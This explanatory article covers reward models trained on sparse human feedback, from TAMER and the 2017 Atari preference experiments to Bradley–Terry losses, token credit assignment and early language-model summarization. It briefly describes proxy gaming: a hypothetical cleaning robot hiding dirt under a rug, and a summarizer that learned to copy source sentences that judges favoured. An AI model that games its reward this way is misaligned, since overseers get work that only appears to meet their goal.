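# Reward models trained on sparse human feedback

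## What does it mean to train a system on human feedback about a few of its actions?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a computer system using people's judgements of a small sample of its actions. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then use it to score the actions that people did not judge. The method suits tasks whose goal a person can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. To write a formula for that task, a programmer would have to define a good scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings.

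### An agent that takes 50 million steps

An old Atari video game is a useful first example because it has few parts. The agent is the program that plays the game. Fifteen times per second of game time, it receives an observation (the last four frames of the screen) and sends back an action (a joystick move or a press of the fire button). The policy is the part of the agent that chooses the action. For Atari, it is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. In language model training, the policy is the model that writes the response.

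A reward is a number attached to a step that measures how good the step was. In ordinary Atari training the game itself supplies it, as points gained. Reinforcement learning is the process of trial and error that adjusts the policy so that rewards add up to more over time. Writing $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, the policy should make the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

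as large as possible, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Christiano and colleagues set it to 0.99 for Atari, so a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now.

The agents started from random play and trained for 50 million steps on each game, or roughly 930 hours of play at normal speed. Contractors in the same experiments took three to five seconds for an average judgement. If a person had to judge every step in place of the game's points, 50 million judgements at four seconds each would take about 55,000 hours, or some 28 working years. At the minimum wage that the researchers used to price human labour, this would cost around 400,000 dollars, compared with about 25 dollars for the computing.

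The person could judge a stretch of play at a time. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips, which are short runs of consecutive observations and actions, each 25 steps long in the Atari games. A person who judged two clips at once would need a million judgements to cover the whole run. That is still about 1,100 hours of work for one agent learning one game, and the next agent would need the same work again. Covering everything is impractical at either rate, and the researchers concluded that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude.

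In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a person compares two clips and judges which is better, declares a tie, or declines to answer. A score out of ten would depend on the judge's standard, which can drift from day to day. The paper reports that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. The reward model learns from the comparisons to assign a number to any step of play, whether or not a person has judged it, and reinforcement learning uses those numbers as if the game had supplied them.

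The labelled fraction is the share of the agent's actions during training that a person judged. If people judged 500,000 of 50 million actions, the fraction would be 1%. The central question is how small this fraction can get before the agent learns the wrong thing.

### A missing judgement is not a zero

The word "sparse" describes two different problems, which need different remedies. With sparse reward, the agent receives a reward at every step, but the reward is nearly always zero. In a maze that gives one point at the exit, for example, the agent receives an accurate zero for every earlier move, but it still has to find the exit and then work out which of those moves deserve credit. With sparse feedback, every step has some value to the person, possibly a large one, but the person has judged only a few steps, so an action may have been very good or very bad with no record of which.

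A task can have both sparse rewards and sparse human feedback. In Atari games where points are rare, two clips often contain no points at all, and a judge who goes strictly by points will call a tie. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model still learned a good deal from such ties, so long as they were not too common. A tie still gives the reward model a judgement to learn from, which it doesn't get from a clip that nobody watched.

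If a program records zero for every step that nobody judged, the damage depends on why those steps went unjudged. Suppose each step is judged at random with probability $p$. An action worth $r$ then has an average recorded value of $pr$. Every action's value shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of actions survives on average, but the estimates are very noisy. Dividing by $p$ to restore the scale leaves each single-step estimate with a variance of $r^2(1-p)/p$, and at $p = 0.01$ the typical error is about ten times the size of the reward. If the judgements instead depend on when a person is paying attention, even the ranking can be wrong. For example, if a trainer sleeps through the second half of every game, losing a ship late in the game carries no penalty in the record.

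*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a system in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. When the trainer presses neither, the program leaves its model of the trainer unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or may have been satisfied and stopped giving feedback.

### Early systems that learned from a person's judgements

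*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) is a useful place to begin the history because it proposed training a model to predict people's feedback. Some earlier agents, such as Cobot, which operated in an online text community, used the feedback directly as the reward. In experiments in 2009, nine people trained agents to play Tetris using TAMER. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The closest rival among the methods the researchers surveyed needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and the agents kept playing with what they had learned. However, methods that searched over whole policies eventually reached a much higher peak, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

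TAMER uses its model differently from the way the reward model is used in the Atari case. The program picks the action it expects the trainer to approve of most right now, without adding up future approval. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has weighed the long-run effects before pressing the key. This makes learning quick, but the trainer has to look ahead and recognize a good move at about the time it happens. In their second task, where a car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to label a single action. The program therefore spread the feedback from each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

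The trainer does not have to be good at the task. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), a survey of such methods, describes a later version of TAMER whose agent outplayed its trainers.

A second line of work came out of robotics and used rankings instead of key presses. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarms of small robots. Nobody could say what reward an individual robot should get, because the desired behaviour was defined for the whole swarm, and nobody could demonstrate that behaviour by hand. But an expert could still tell a better performance from a worse one. So the robot runs a policy, the expert ranks the run against earlier ones, and the program uses the rankings to estimate how good any run is. It then uses that estimate to produce the next policy to try.

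The program estimates the value of a run as the weighted sum $\langle w, u\rangle$, where $u$ lists the fraction of time the robot spent in each kind of situation, as registered by its sensors and motors. It chooses the weights $w$ so that, as far as possible, each run the expert preferred scores clearly higher than the run it was compared with. The method was intended to need only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings.

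*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a rule for choosing which policy to show the expert next. On the same car-in-a-valley problem and on a simulated problem of setting cancer drug doses, the agent had to show the expert about 15 policies to catch up with a method that had started from an expert's own demonstration. It received one bit of feedback on each policy, which was whether it was better than the previous best. But the "expert" in these tests was a fixed formula that applied one standard throughout, and the policies were neural networks with only 37 and 397 adjustable numbers. The results show that a few bits can be enough when the judge is consistent and the problem is small.

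Both of these systems relied on judgments of whole performances. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli instead asked for comparisons between two snippets, typically ten steps long, that started from the same state. A snippet is easier to take in than a complete run, and the shared starting state makes the comparison fair, but it requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state. An automated expert again gave the answers. The Atari experiments of 2017 also used short clips, but the clips didn't have to start from the same state.

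### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

In May 2016 Paul Christiano set out the general problem in an informal essay, "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, drew heavily on it. The agent acts through many episodes, each one attempt at the task from start to finish, but it sees its reward on only a small fraction of the steps or episodes. It is evaluated on its reward across all episodes, including the rewards it never saw. In the random version of the problem, chance decides which rewards the agent sees. In the active version, the agent requests them, and a good method needs few requests as well as little training time.

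The designer of such an agent could simply throw away the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. Amodei and colleagues treat this as the baseline to beat and expect it to be very slow. With rewards on 10% of episodes, an agent that needs 50 million labelled steps must take 500 million in all. This saves the person no time, because the agent still needs as many labelled steps as before. The same 28 working years are just spread over a longer run. Christiano and colleagues cite two systems, published in 2011 and 2017, that learned only during episodes in which the trainer was giving feedback, but judge the approach infeasible for Atari.

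The alternative is to learn to predict the missing reward. The program fits a model to the labelled steps or episodes, uses it to estimate the reward for the unlabelled ones, and gives those estimates less weight where the model is unsure. The agent can then practise on the unlabelled experience too. Unlabelled steps are also useful for learning which actions lead to which situations, which requires no human judgement. The person conveys what good play looks like, and the agent learns through practice how to achieve it. The drawback is that most of the rewards used in training are guesses.

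Amodei and colleagues illustrate the prediction step with an office-cleaning robot whose true reward is a detailed human inspection. The robot might learn that a user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the inspection result well, and later that visible dirt is a useful guide that takes even less effort to check. They argue that the robot would have no reason to sweep dirt under the rug, since that would break the link between the user's reaction and the true reward. This seems right only if some inspections look under rugs, because otherwise the labels would not distinguish removing dirt from hiding it there.

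*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed testing whether an agent given the reward on only a random 10% of episodes could learn nearly as fast as one given it on every episode. The first test would use a simple control task, such as moving a cart to keep a hinged pole balanced on top of it. The paper described success as quite likely because the rewards in such tasks have so little structure. The next test would use Atari games, perhaps with the agent requesting the reward for a few well-chosen frames, and the one after that would use a task with a much more complicated reward that a human could provide directly. Christiano and Amodei were among those who took up Atari the following year, using human comparisons on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. They blacked out the on-screen score so that the reward model could not simply copy it.

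Human judgement is now one of several ways to supply a reward that nobody has written by hand. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts learning from human feedback and the training of reasoning models in the same part, and lists "preference rewards" next to "verifier-based objectives". A verifier is a program that checks an output automatically, for instance by running code against a set of tests. A good verifier can score every output, so there are no missing rewards to predict. Learned reward models are then left for tasks where no program can check the result and the standard is what people would prefer. Even there, a language model can replace the human judge, which makes it practical to collect judgements in bulk. Someone still has to check whether the model's judgements agree with people's, which is possible only on cases that people have judged.

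## How does one comparison become a reward on every action?

A comparison shows only which of two clips a person preferred, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every step. The 2017 Atari system turns comparisons into these rewards with a reward model, a neural network that takes the same four frames as the policy and predicts the reward for that step.

### Three processes at once

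Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy plays, the reward model scores every step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the sum of those scores. The second process takes pairs of clips from this play, sends them to a person to compare, and stores the answers, leaving out any pair the person declined to judge. The third process adjusts the reward model to fit the stored answers, and the first process then scores new play with the updated model.

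The processes run asynchronously, so the rewards change while the policy is still learning from them. The same action may get a reward of 0.3 now and 0.1 an hour later. The researchers therefore chose policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to high reward and had already worked in settings where the reward kept changing.

An untrained reward model returns meaningless scores, and a policy that learns from them could settle into bad play that later corrections never undo. The researchers therefore trained the reward model on 500 comparisons of clips from a randomly initialised policy before reinforcement learning began. They then asked for comparisons less and less often. The rate had roughly halved by 5 million frames and fallen to about a tenth of its initial level by 45 million. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, which kept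 old answers from diluting the effect of new ones.

### From two clips to a probability

The stored answers contain no reward for any single step. The third process looks for step scores that would make the person's choices likely, and for that it needs a formula that turns scores into the chance of a choice. Write $S_A$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and $S_B$ for the sum over clip B. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is

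$$\hat P[A \succ B] = \frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_A - S_B)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. As the right-hand form shows, only the difference between the sums matters. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose clip A has three steps with predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and clip B has three steps with 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The sums are 1 and 0, so the chance that the person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%.

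The cross-entropy loss measures how badly such predictions fit the answers:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( \mu_A \ln \hat P[A \succ B] + \mu_B \ln \hat P[B \succ A] \right),$$

where the sum runs over all stored comparisons. If the person chose A, then $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$. A tie sets both to one half. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training lowers the total by changing the network's weights, and with them the predicted rewards.

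Christiano and colleagues changed the formula to assume that 10% of answers are random, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. The prediction for A becomes $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.05$, or 71%. The change matters more when the sums are far apart. If they differ by 6, the plain formula gives the worse clip a chance of about 0.25%, and a mistaken answer in its favor has nearly the largest effect on the scores that any answer can have. Under the changed formula, predictions stay between 5% and 95%, and the same mistake has about 4% of that effect.

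The formula also assumes that the judge doesn't care whether a good moment comes early or late, since it adds up the rewards for a clip's steps without discounting. And it assumes that people make mistakes most often when the two clips are almost equally good.

To test whether comparisons lost useful information, the researchers trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward instead of learning from comparisons. In the simulated robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that exact totals were hard to predict. In Atari, neither approach was consistently better.

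### How the credit reaches the right step

Suppose the person picked clip A. Calculus gives the change in the loss when the predicted reward of one step in A, $\hat r_t$, goes up slightly:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial \hat r_t} = \hat P[A \succ B] - 1 \approx -0.27.$$

Each of the three steps in A gets an upward push of 0.27, and each step in B gets a downward push of the same size (0.25 when allowing for 10% random answers). The step that already scored 0.5 gets the same push as the step that scored 0.2, regardless of which one the person liked. The loss depends only on each clip's total score, so one comparison doesn't show how to divide the credit among the steps in a clip.

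Comparisons of other clips determine how credit is divided among the steps in a clip. Suppose a toy game has three kinds of step, which are hitting an enemy, moving left and moving right. All scores start at zero, so the model gives each clip in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, and every push to a score is 0.5. A person prefers the clip (hit, left, left) to (right, right, right) and, in a second pair, (hit, right, right) to (left, left, left).

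| Total push from | Hit | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | +0.5 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Second comparison | +0.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Both | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

After the first comparison, moving left appears to be the best action, since it occurred twice in the winning clip. The second comparison cancels that advantage. Only the hit was on the winning side both times, so it ends up with the highest score. If hits and left moves always occurred together, no number of comparisons could separate them, which is one way a reward model can fit the labels for the wrong reason.

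A real Atari screen almost never repeats exactly, so the reward model cannot keep a table like this one. Instead, changing the network's weights to raise one screen's score also raises the scores of screens that the network processes similarly. The equal push therefore applies to the network's outputs, but how much each score changes depends on what the steps have in common.

Some credit goes to steps that merely come before the good one. If the agent usually lines up a shot shortly before a hit, lining up appears in many winning clips and earns a positive score. This earlier reward can help the agent. In the robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that the earlier reward may be why.

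An Atari clip lasts only 1.7 seconds, and many actions have effects well after that, but the judges did not have to consider those later effects. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which better things happen and to ignore how the agent got into its situation, for instance how many lives it had left. The reinforcement learning algorithm connects an action to its later effects by adding up predicted rewards over hundreds of steps, whereas in TAMER the trainer had to take those effects into account.

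Clip length is a compromise. With single frames in the robot tasks, the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same result. People also took a while to understand very short clips. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame, since one answer had to cover more steps. The researchers tried to pick the shortest clips for which the time people took grew in proportion to clip length.

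### What comparisons leave open

Adding 1 to the predicted reward of every possible step raises the sum for every 25-step clip by 25. The difference between any two clips stays the same, and so does every prediction about which clip a person will prefer. The comparisons therefore cannot determine this constant, and one reward model may assign −1 to a typical step while another that fits the data equally well assigns +1.

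In a game that never ends, the constant raises the discounted total of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The constant would matter if the agent could end the game early, because a bonus of 1 per step rewards stalling and a penalty of 1 per step rewards dying quickly. The Atari agents received no signal when a life or a game ended, so for them play was one continuous run. The researchers removed the signal because it would have revealed something about the task, but removing it also prevents the constant from changing which policy is best.

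The Bradley–Terry formula ties the scale of the scores to the judge's reliability: a gap of 1 means the judge picks the higher-scoring clip 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. If a judge never made a mistake, bigger gaps would always fit the answers better, and the scores would grow until something else stopped them. Reinforcement learning doesn't require the true scale, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the scale does affect the size of each training update.

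Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the scores, shifting them to a mean of zero and scaling them to a fixed standard deviation, which was 0.05 for Atari and 1 for the robots. In Atari, this let them keep the same reinforcement learning settings as for the game's real reward. If we normalise just the six steps of the example, the Atari version subtracts the mean of 0.17 and multiplies by about 0.25. The step that scored 0.5 becomes 0.08, and the step that scored 0.1 becomes −0.02, which is negative only because the step scored below average.

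In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what comparisons can reveal about a reward even with unlimited data. They showed that a judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. Suppose a safe move is worth 1, and a gamble gives either 0 or a larger prize with equal chances. The gamble is better on average if the prize is 3, but the safe move is better if the prize is 1.5. A perfect judge who compares single outcomes always prefers the prize to the safe move, and so gives the same answers in both cases. A judge whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula picks the prize over the safe move 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second, so how often the judge picks the prize shows how large it is.

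This requires a very large number of answers and a judge who errs exactly as the formula assumes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data sets are finite and people are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly. Their proof also allows clips of any length, including empty ones, so comparing a single step with an empty clip would determine the constant. They leave open what happens when all clips must have a certain length, as in Atari.

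Comparisons of complete runs leave the reward more ambiguous than comparisons of clips do. Suppose we assign each situation $s$ in the game an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, the same for all starting situations, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a complete run the additions cancel out, apart from one term for the starting situation that all runs share. The change therefore doesn't affect any comparison of complete runs, though it also leaves the best policy the same. It can affect comparisons of clips that begin in the middle of play, because their starting terms differ.

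### One score for a whole response

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here the person compares two responses to the same prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual design of the reward model. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number, $r(x, y)$, for the prompt $x$ and the response $y$. The loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ is

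$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))}}.$$

This is the loss from the Atari system, with one score for the whole text in place of the sum over steps. The standard reward model scores the complete response rather than individual tokens, and many implementations treat that response as a single action, so a "reward on every action" means a reward on every response. If the policy writes 100,000 responses during training, each one gets a score, regardless of length.

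A judge may also say how much better one response is. When training its language model Llama 2, Meta used these ratings to subtract a margin from the difference in scores, so that a clear win had to produce a wider gap than a narrow one. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it at larger scale.

The undetermined constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. The loss stays the same if the reward model adds 5 to every answer about cooking and nothing to any answer about law. A raw score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not show which response was better. Training algorithms deal with this by using an advantage, which measures how much better a response is than the average response to the same prompt.

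Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use a simple version in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They take two responses to the same prompt, compute the Bradley–Terry chance that the first one wins, and subtract one half. If the first response scores 1 point higher, its signal is $0.73 - 0.5 = 0.23$ and the other's is −0.23. Anything the reward model adds to both scores cancels.

Most training also includes a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Training then aims to maximise

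$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference gives to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name. Suppose the policy has doubled the probability of 20 tokens in a response and left the others alone. The logarithm is $20 \times \ln 2$, or about 13.9, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is 0.69. The change pays off only if it raises the reward model's score by more than that. The penalty thus keeps the policy fairly close to the kind of text it wrote before, though it cannot tell a harmful change from a useful one.

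The reference can change during training. Asghari and colleagues use a running average of the policy's past weights, so their penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it eventually moves from its starting point.

The score for the whole response still has to be applied to its tokens. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. In the simplest algorithms, the policy update multiplies every term by the same advantage. If the signal is 0.23, all 300 tokens of a 300-token response get 0.23, whether they belong to the sentence that answered the question or to a polite opening. The push is equal, as it was for the Atari clips, but here it acts on the policy, and the useful tokens stand out only after many responses.

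PPO, an algorithm that many early systems used, adds another network, called a value function, to improve on this. At each token, the value function predicts the reward still to come, and PPO subtracts this prediction from the reward the response earned to get the token's advantage. Say a response scores 1. If the prediction was 0.2 before the decisive sentence and 0.9 after it, tokens before the sentence get an advantage of 0.8 and tokens after it get 0.1. The value function is a large language model that developers have to train and store, and its predictions are only estimates.

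### Scoring single steps and tokens

Newer methods try to make the reward itself more fine-grained. A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning, such as one line of a mathematical solution. Each step in the training data usually has a label of correct, neutral or incorrect, which the model learns to predict. Lambert contrasts this with an outcome reward model, which learns to predict at every token whether the final answer will be right. Its training labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through an error is labeled correct at every token.

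Step labels are expensive, because a solution with 20 steps needs up to 20 judgements. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a trade-off between how accurate the labels are and how many developers can afford. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, a well-known set of mathematical solutions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists two substitutes for human labels: automated judges, and estimates made by having a model finish the solution many times.

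The second substitute comes from Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains, a language model continues the solution from a given step $N$ times, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step 4 and only one of eight after step 5, the scores are 0.75 and 0.125, and step 5 probably contains a mistake. The method requires the correct answer but doesn't require a person to read the steps. Because the score measures how likely the model is to succeed from a step rather than whether the step is correct, a wrong step that the model usually corrects later will score well.

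Generating eight continuations from each step of a 20-step solution takes 160 continuations. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a method that avoids generating them. It scores each step by how much the step raises the probability a model assigns to the right answer compared with a wrong one. The paper reports a saving of more than 80% in time and computation.

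Other methods need no new labels because they divide up the ordinary score for the whole response. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) describes one called RED, which scores the response after each token and credits the token with the change. If the score of the unfinished text goes from 0.1 to 0.4, then 0.3 and then 0.9, the three tokens get 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to the total rise of 0.8. RED's weakness is that it uses a reward model trained on complete responses to score fragments. The paper's own method uses the reward model's gradients to estimate which token updates will raise the score most, and gives those tokens more weight. A penalty keeps the weights from moving too far from an even split.

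Direct preference optimisation also provides token scores, without a separate reward model. It trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, and $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each token then works as an implied reward. But *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compared these values with those from a modified method on held-out pairs and found the standard version imprecise at the token level. This is unsurprising, since the training data only records which complete response was better.

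Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that splitting the score too finely can do harm, because people judge claims and sentences, and a single token's score may mostly reflect noise in the reward model. Their method first divides the score among sentences. It replaces each sentence with alternatives and measures how the score of the whole response changes. It then uses a rule from bargaining theory to convert these changes into shares that add up to the original score, without giving nearly all of it to one sentence. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. If a response scores 2 and one sentence gets 60% of that, its tokens share 1.2, and a token with half the sentence's weight gets 0.6.

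With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, responses from this method beat those from standard training in about 53% of comparisons and lost in 36.5%. They also beat responses from a version that divided the reward among sentences but not tokens, by 54.5% to 35.4%, so some division among tokens helped. A version that only reweighted tokens was more prone to instability early in training when Chen and colleagues used aggressive settings. The tests used one policy model with 9 billion parameters. Language models and reward models judged the responses, so the tests give no direct evidence about what people would prefer.

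Step-level rewards do not always help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying several ways of splitting the reasoning into steps and scoring them, including a language model as judge and fixed rules that checked intermediate values. None gave a useful signal for any of the three model sizes on either data set. A scoring rule that seemed plausible for linear algebra did not carry over to logic.

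The case for finer credit is stronger when developers know which tokens a reward concerns. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) studies training with several rewards, where an even split gives each token the sum of all the advantages, most of them irrelevant to it. In tool calling, for example, one reward depends only on whether the response has the right formatting tags, but an even split also applies it to every other token. The paper compares the even split with a method that differs only in assigning each reward's advantage to the tokens it concerns. This method gave the better average result on all three tasks and all six models.

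## How small has the labelled fraction been, and how well did it work?

For each Atari game in the 2017 experiments, people made 5,500 comparisons. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or 0.55% (slightly less if some clips overlapped). The share fell during training because comparisons became less frequent. If 5,000 of them followed the planned schedule, the share fell from about 2% at the beginning to about 0.2% at the end.

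### Seven Atari games

Christiano and colleagues hid the games' points from these agents and used the points only to measure how well the agents played. They trained other agents directly on the points with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also ran their own method with simulated comparisons, in which a program always preferred the clip that earned more points. Human error cannot explain poor play by agents trained on these simulated comparisons.

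In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on simulated comparisons matched ordinary reinforcement learning or came close, even with only 3,300 comparisons (0.33% of steps). In Seaquest and Qbert, they got near the same level but learned more slowly. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they never caught up but still improved a good deal, often passing the first level of Space Invaders and scoring about 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough comparisons.

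Human comparisons usually worked as well as the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human comparisons performed about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall came from human mistakes, from different contractors judging the same run by different standards, and from contractors working at uneven rates, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow part of the game. Each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results average three, so small differences between them mean little.

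The clearest failure was Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. The agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level. Simulated comparisons worked much better, so the problem was probably in how people judged the clips. The researchers suspect that the clips, which lasted less than two seconds, were too confusing to evaluate.

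In Enduro, a racing game, an agent trained on human comparisons outperformed one ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that used the game's points, and did about as well as another, DQN. An agent that plays at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom earns the points it needs to learn from. People tended to favour any progress towards passing, which gave the human-trained agent something to learn from much earlier.

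People supplied more information than the comparisons alone. Contractors played each game for five minutes before judging, and they had a short guide to good and bad play. The BeamRider guide described shooting enemy ships as good and getting shot as very bad. The 5,500 answers therefore came from people who already had a written version of the goal.

### Simulated robots and new behaviours

The robot tasks needed far fewer comparisons. They ran in a physics simulator, and their true rewards were simple formulas based on positions, distances and speeds. In eight tasks, such as making a legged robot run or keeping a pendulum upright, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, although progress was less steady. Human comparisons were 50% to 100% as useful as simulated ones, depending on the task. Each comparison showed two clips of 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps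 each, so people saw between 21,000 and 84,000 steps in 700 comparisons.

A robot called Ant was an exception, because human comparisons worked much better than the same number of simulated ones. People had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which was a useful early goal. The true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but the programmers' bonus helped less. This is again a single run, and the gain came as much from a good instruction as from the comparisons.

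All these tasks already had a reward formula, which made it possible to measure success. The researchers also tried behaviours that had none, and gave the feedback themselves:

- Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do backflips after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. It landed upright each time and then did another one.
- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
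- An Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, using about 1,300 comparisons. It managed this for much of the game but got confused when the background changed.

The evidence for these behaviours is weaker than for the standard tasks, because people tested them only by watching the agents and judging whether they did what the researchers wanted.

The Enduro agent trained for only 4 million frames. If each frame counts as one step, people saw 65,000 of those steps, or 1.6%. Christiano and colleagues give a figure of less than 1% for their work as a whole. The Enduro share was higher even though the agent needed less than a quarter as many comparisons as a standard Atari agent.

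### What the comparisons cost

For a standard Atari agent, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing cost another $25, for about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor (GPU). Halving the number of comparisons would therefore have cut the total from $61 to $43. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns.

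This conclusion depends on the judgments needing no expertise and taking only a few seconds each. It also leaves out the time the researchers spent writing instructions and managing contractors.

### When more comparisons did not help

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) followed up with nine games and up to 6,800 comparisons per agent. The clips were the same length and training lasted 50 million steps, so the comparisons covered up to 0.68% of steps. Other agents had a half, a quarter or a sixth as many comparisons. Most comparisons were simulated, but contractors provided them in some runs.

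In two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress. These games are hard to explore, and a judge can't reward good play that never appears in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues therefore first trained the agents to imitate recordings of an expert playing. Combining imitation with comparisons worked in Montezuma's Revenge, but in Private Eye it usually did worse than imitation alone.

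The most striking contrast was in Qbert, where an agent with expert demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons (0.11% of steps) outperformed one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. It did better because of the demonstrations, which are human input that the labelled fraction doesn't count. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

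### Language models from 2019 to 2022

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In two of their tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. People saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. For each style, they made 5,000 choices, covering 20,000 continuations. The policy then wrote 2 million continuations for the reward model to score.

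People preferred the trained model's continuations to those of the original model 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made almost no difference. The original model could already write in both styles, so it mainly had to learn from the choices which style people wanted.

Summarization was harder. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices for each of two data sets, one of Reddit posts and one of news articles, again with four options per choice and 2 million responses in training. On Reddit posts, judges preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. A program that copied the first three sentences beat the model on both data sets.

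Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each data set and found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news. But nobody had intended to train a program that copies. The researchers think some judges looked for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy. On Reddit summaries, the researchers' own choices matched the hired judges' only 46% of the time. Random guessing would have matched 25% of the time, and the researchers matched each other about 60% of the time. More choices from the same judges would have trained the reward model to reproduce their preference for copied text more precisely.

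A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used a similar number of judgements, with 64,832 comparisons of two summaries and a training run of 1 million responses. But the researchers supervised the judges much more closely. They trained each judge, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the judges' answers against their own. On one set of test comparisons, judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73%.

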